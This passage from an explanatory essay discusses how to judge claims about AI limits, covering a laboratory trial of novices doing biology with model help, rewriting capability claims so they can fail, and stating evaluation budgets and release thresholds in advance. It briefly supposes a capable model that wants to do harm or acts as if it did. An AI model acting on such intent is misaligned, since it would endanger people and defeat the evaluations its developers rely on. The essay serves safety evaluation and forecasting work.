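A critic could say that past mistakes about translation and reading comprehension are weak evidence about weapons or takeovers. AI can learn from vast amounts of writing on the internet, but from few detailed records of failed laboratory work. A program can also practise writing quickly and cheaply, while a cell culture takes weeks. People who doubted Google Translate mostly argued from a few examples, whereas developers now run planned tests with a human comparison group.

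The objection is right about physical work, and the laboratory trial supports it. It is much weaker for hacking and AI research, which consist mostly of reading and writing text and code, and where computers can quickly check much of the result. In those areas, the late-2010s claims are probably the closest comparison available. They provide almost no evidence about whether a capable model would want to do harm, or at least act as if it did, a question critics in 2018 seldom asked.

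The record can also lead people to expect too much of AI. It consists largely of famous claims, most of the failed method claims were refuted by a single success, and some limits still hold. Kalai and colleagues proved that no algorithm can work out a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't contain it. Carlini gives the example of someone in the 1960s who watched NASA reach the moon within a decade and expected a base there soon, but the government cut the programme's funding. When Carlini wrote, the cost of training a language model had risen from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions in five years, so a shortage of money or data could slow AI as well.

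Another mistake is to infer danger directly from ability. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and expert forecasters predicted that models would raise the novices' success rate from 12% to 27%. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help. A model's high score on a virology test means that one obstacle to causing harm has become smaller, which is a good reason to check the others. Someone who wants to cause harm would still need materials, skill, money and time to work undetected.

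### How to write a limit that can fail

A useful limit claim specifies the system, the date, the test and the result that would refute it. The table shows three common claims rewritten in this way. The details are illustrative, and people who hold these views might choose others.

| Loose claim | A version that can fail |
|---|---|
| AI can't help novices do dangerous biology | Eight weeks with the models available in August 2025 does not double the share of novices who complete the trial's three central tasks. A larger trial of the same design could refute this. |
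| Language models can't become dangerous without a new idea | Until the end of 2028, no system built around a text-predicting network, whatever its tools or further training, will run a month-long AI research project to a standard that outside experts accept from a senior researcher. One such system would refute this. |
| Superintelligence is far off | There is an 80% chance that on 1 January 2029 human specialists will still beat every AI system, judged blind, in at least one of ten fields named today. Scoring many such forecasts would show whether the forecaster's 80% means 80%. |

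The second row deliberately includes tools and further training. Otherwise, its author could dismiss any success by saying the system was no longer a pure language model, which would reopen the dispute over what counts as scaling.

A claim that a developer relies on to release a model should also state how hard the testers tried, including the time and money they allowed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure of the RNA test when it had examples of earlier attempts and 24 hours instead of two, so a score means little without the testers' budget. The claim should expire when the developer releases a stronger model or when users find a much better way to work with the old one, and someone should then test it again.

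The developer should also say beforehand what it will do if the claim fails, because the pressure to reinterpret a result is greatest when a product is ready to release. Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz's question by publishing, before it tests its next model, the feasibility score at which it would treat the model as having reached CB-2.
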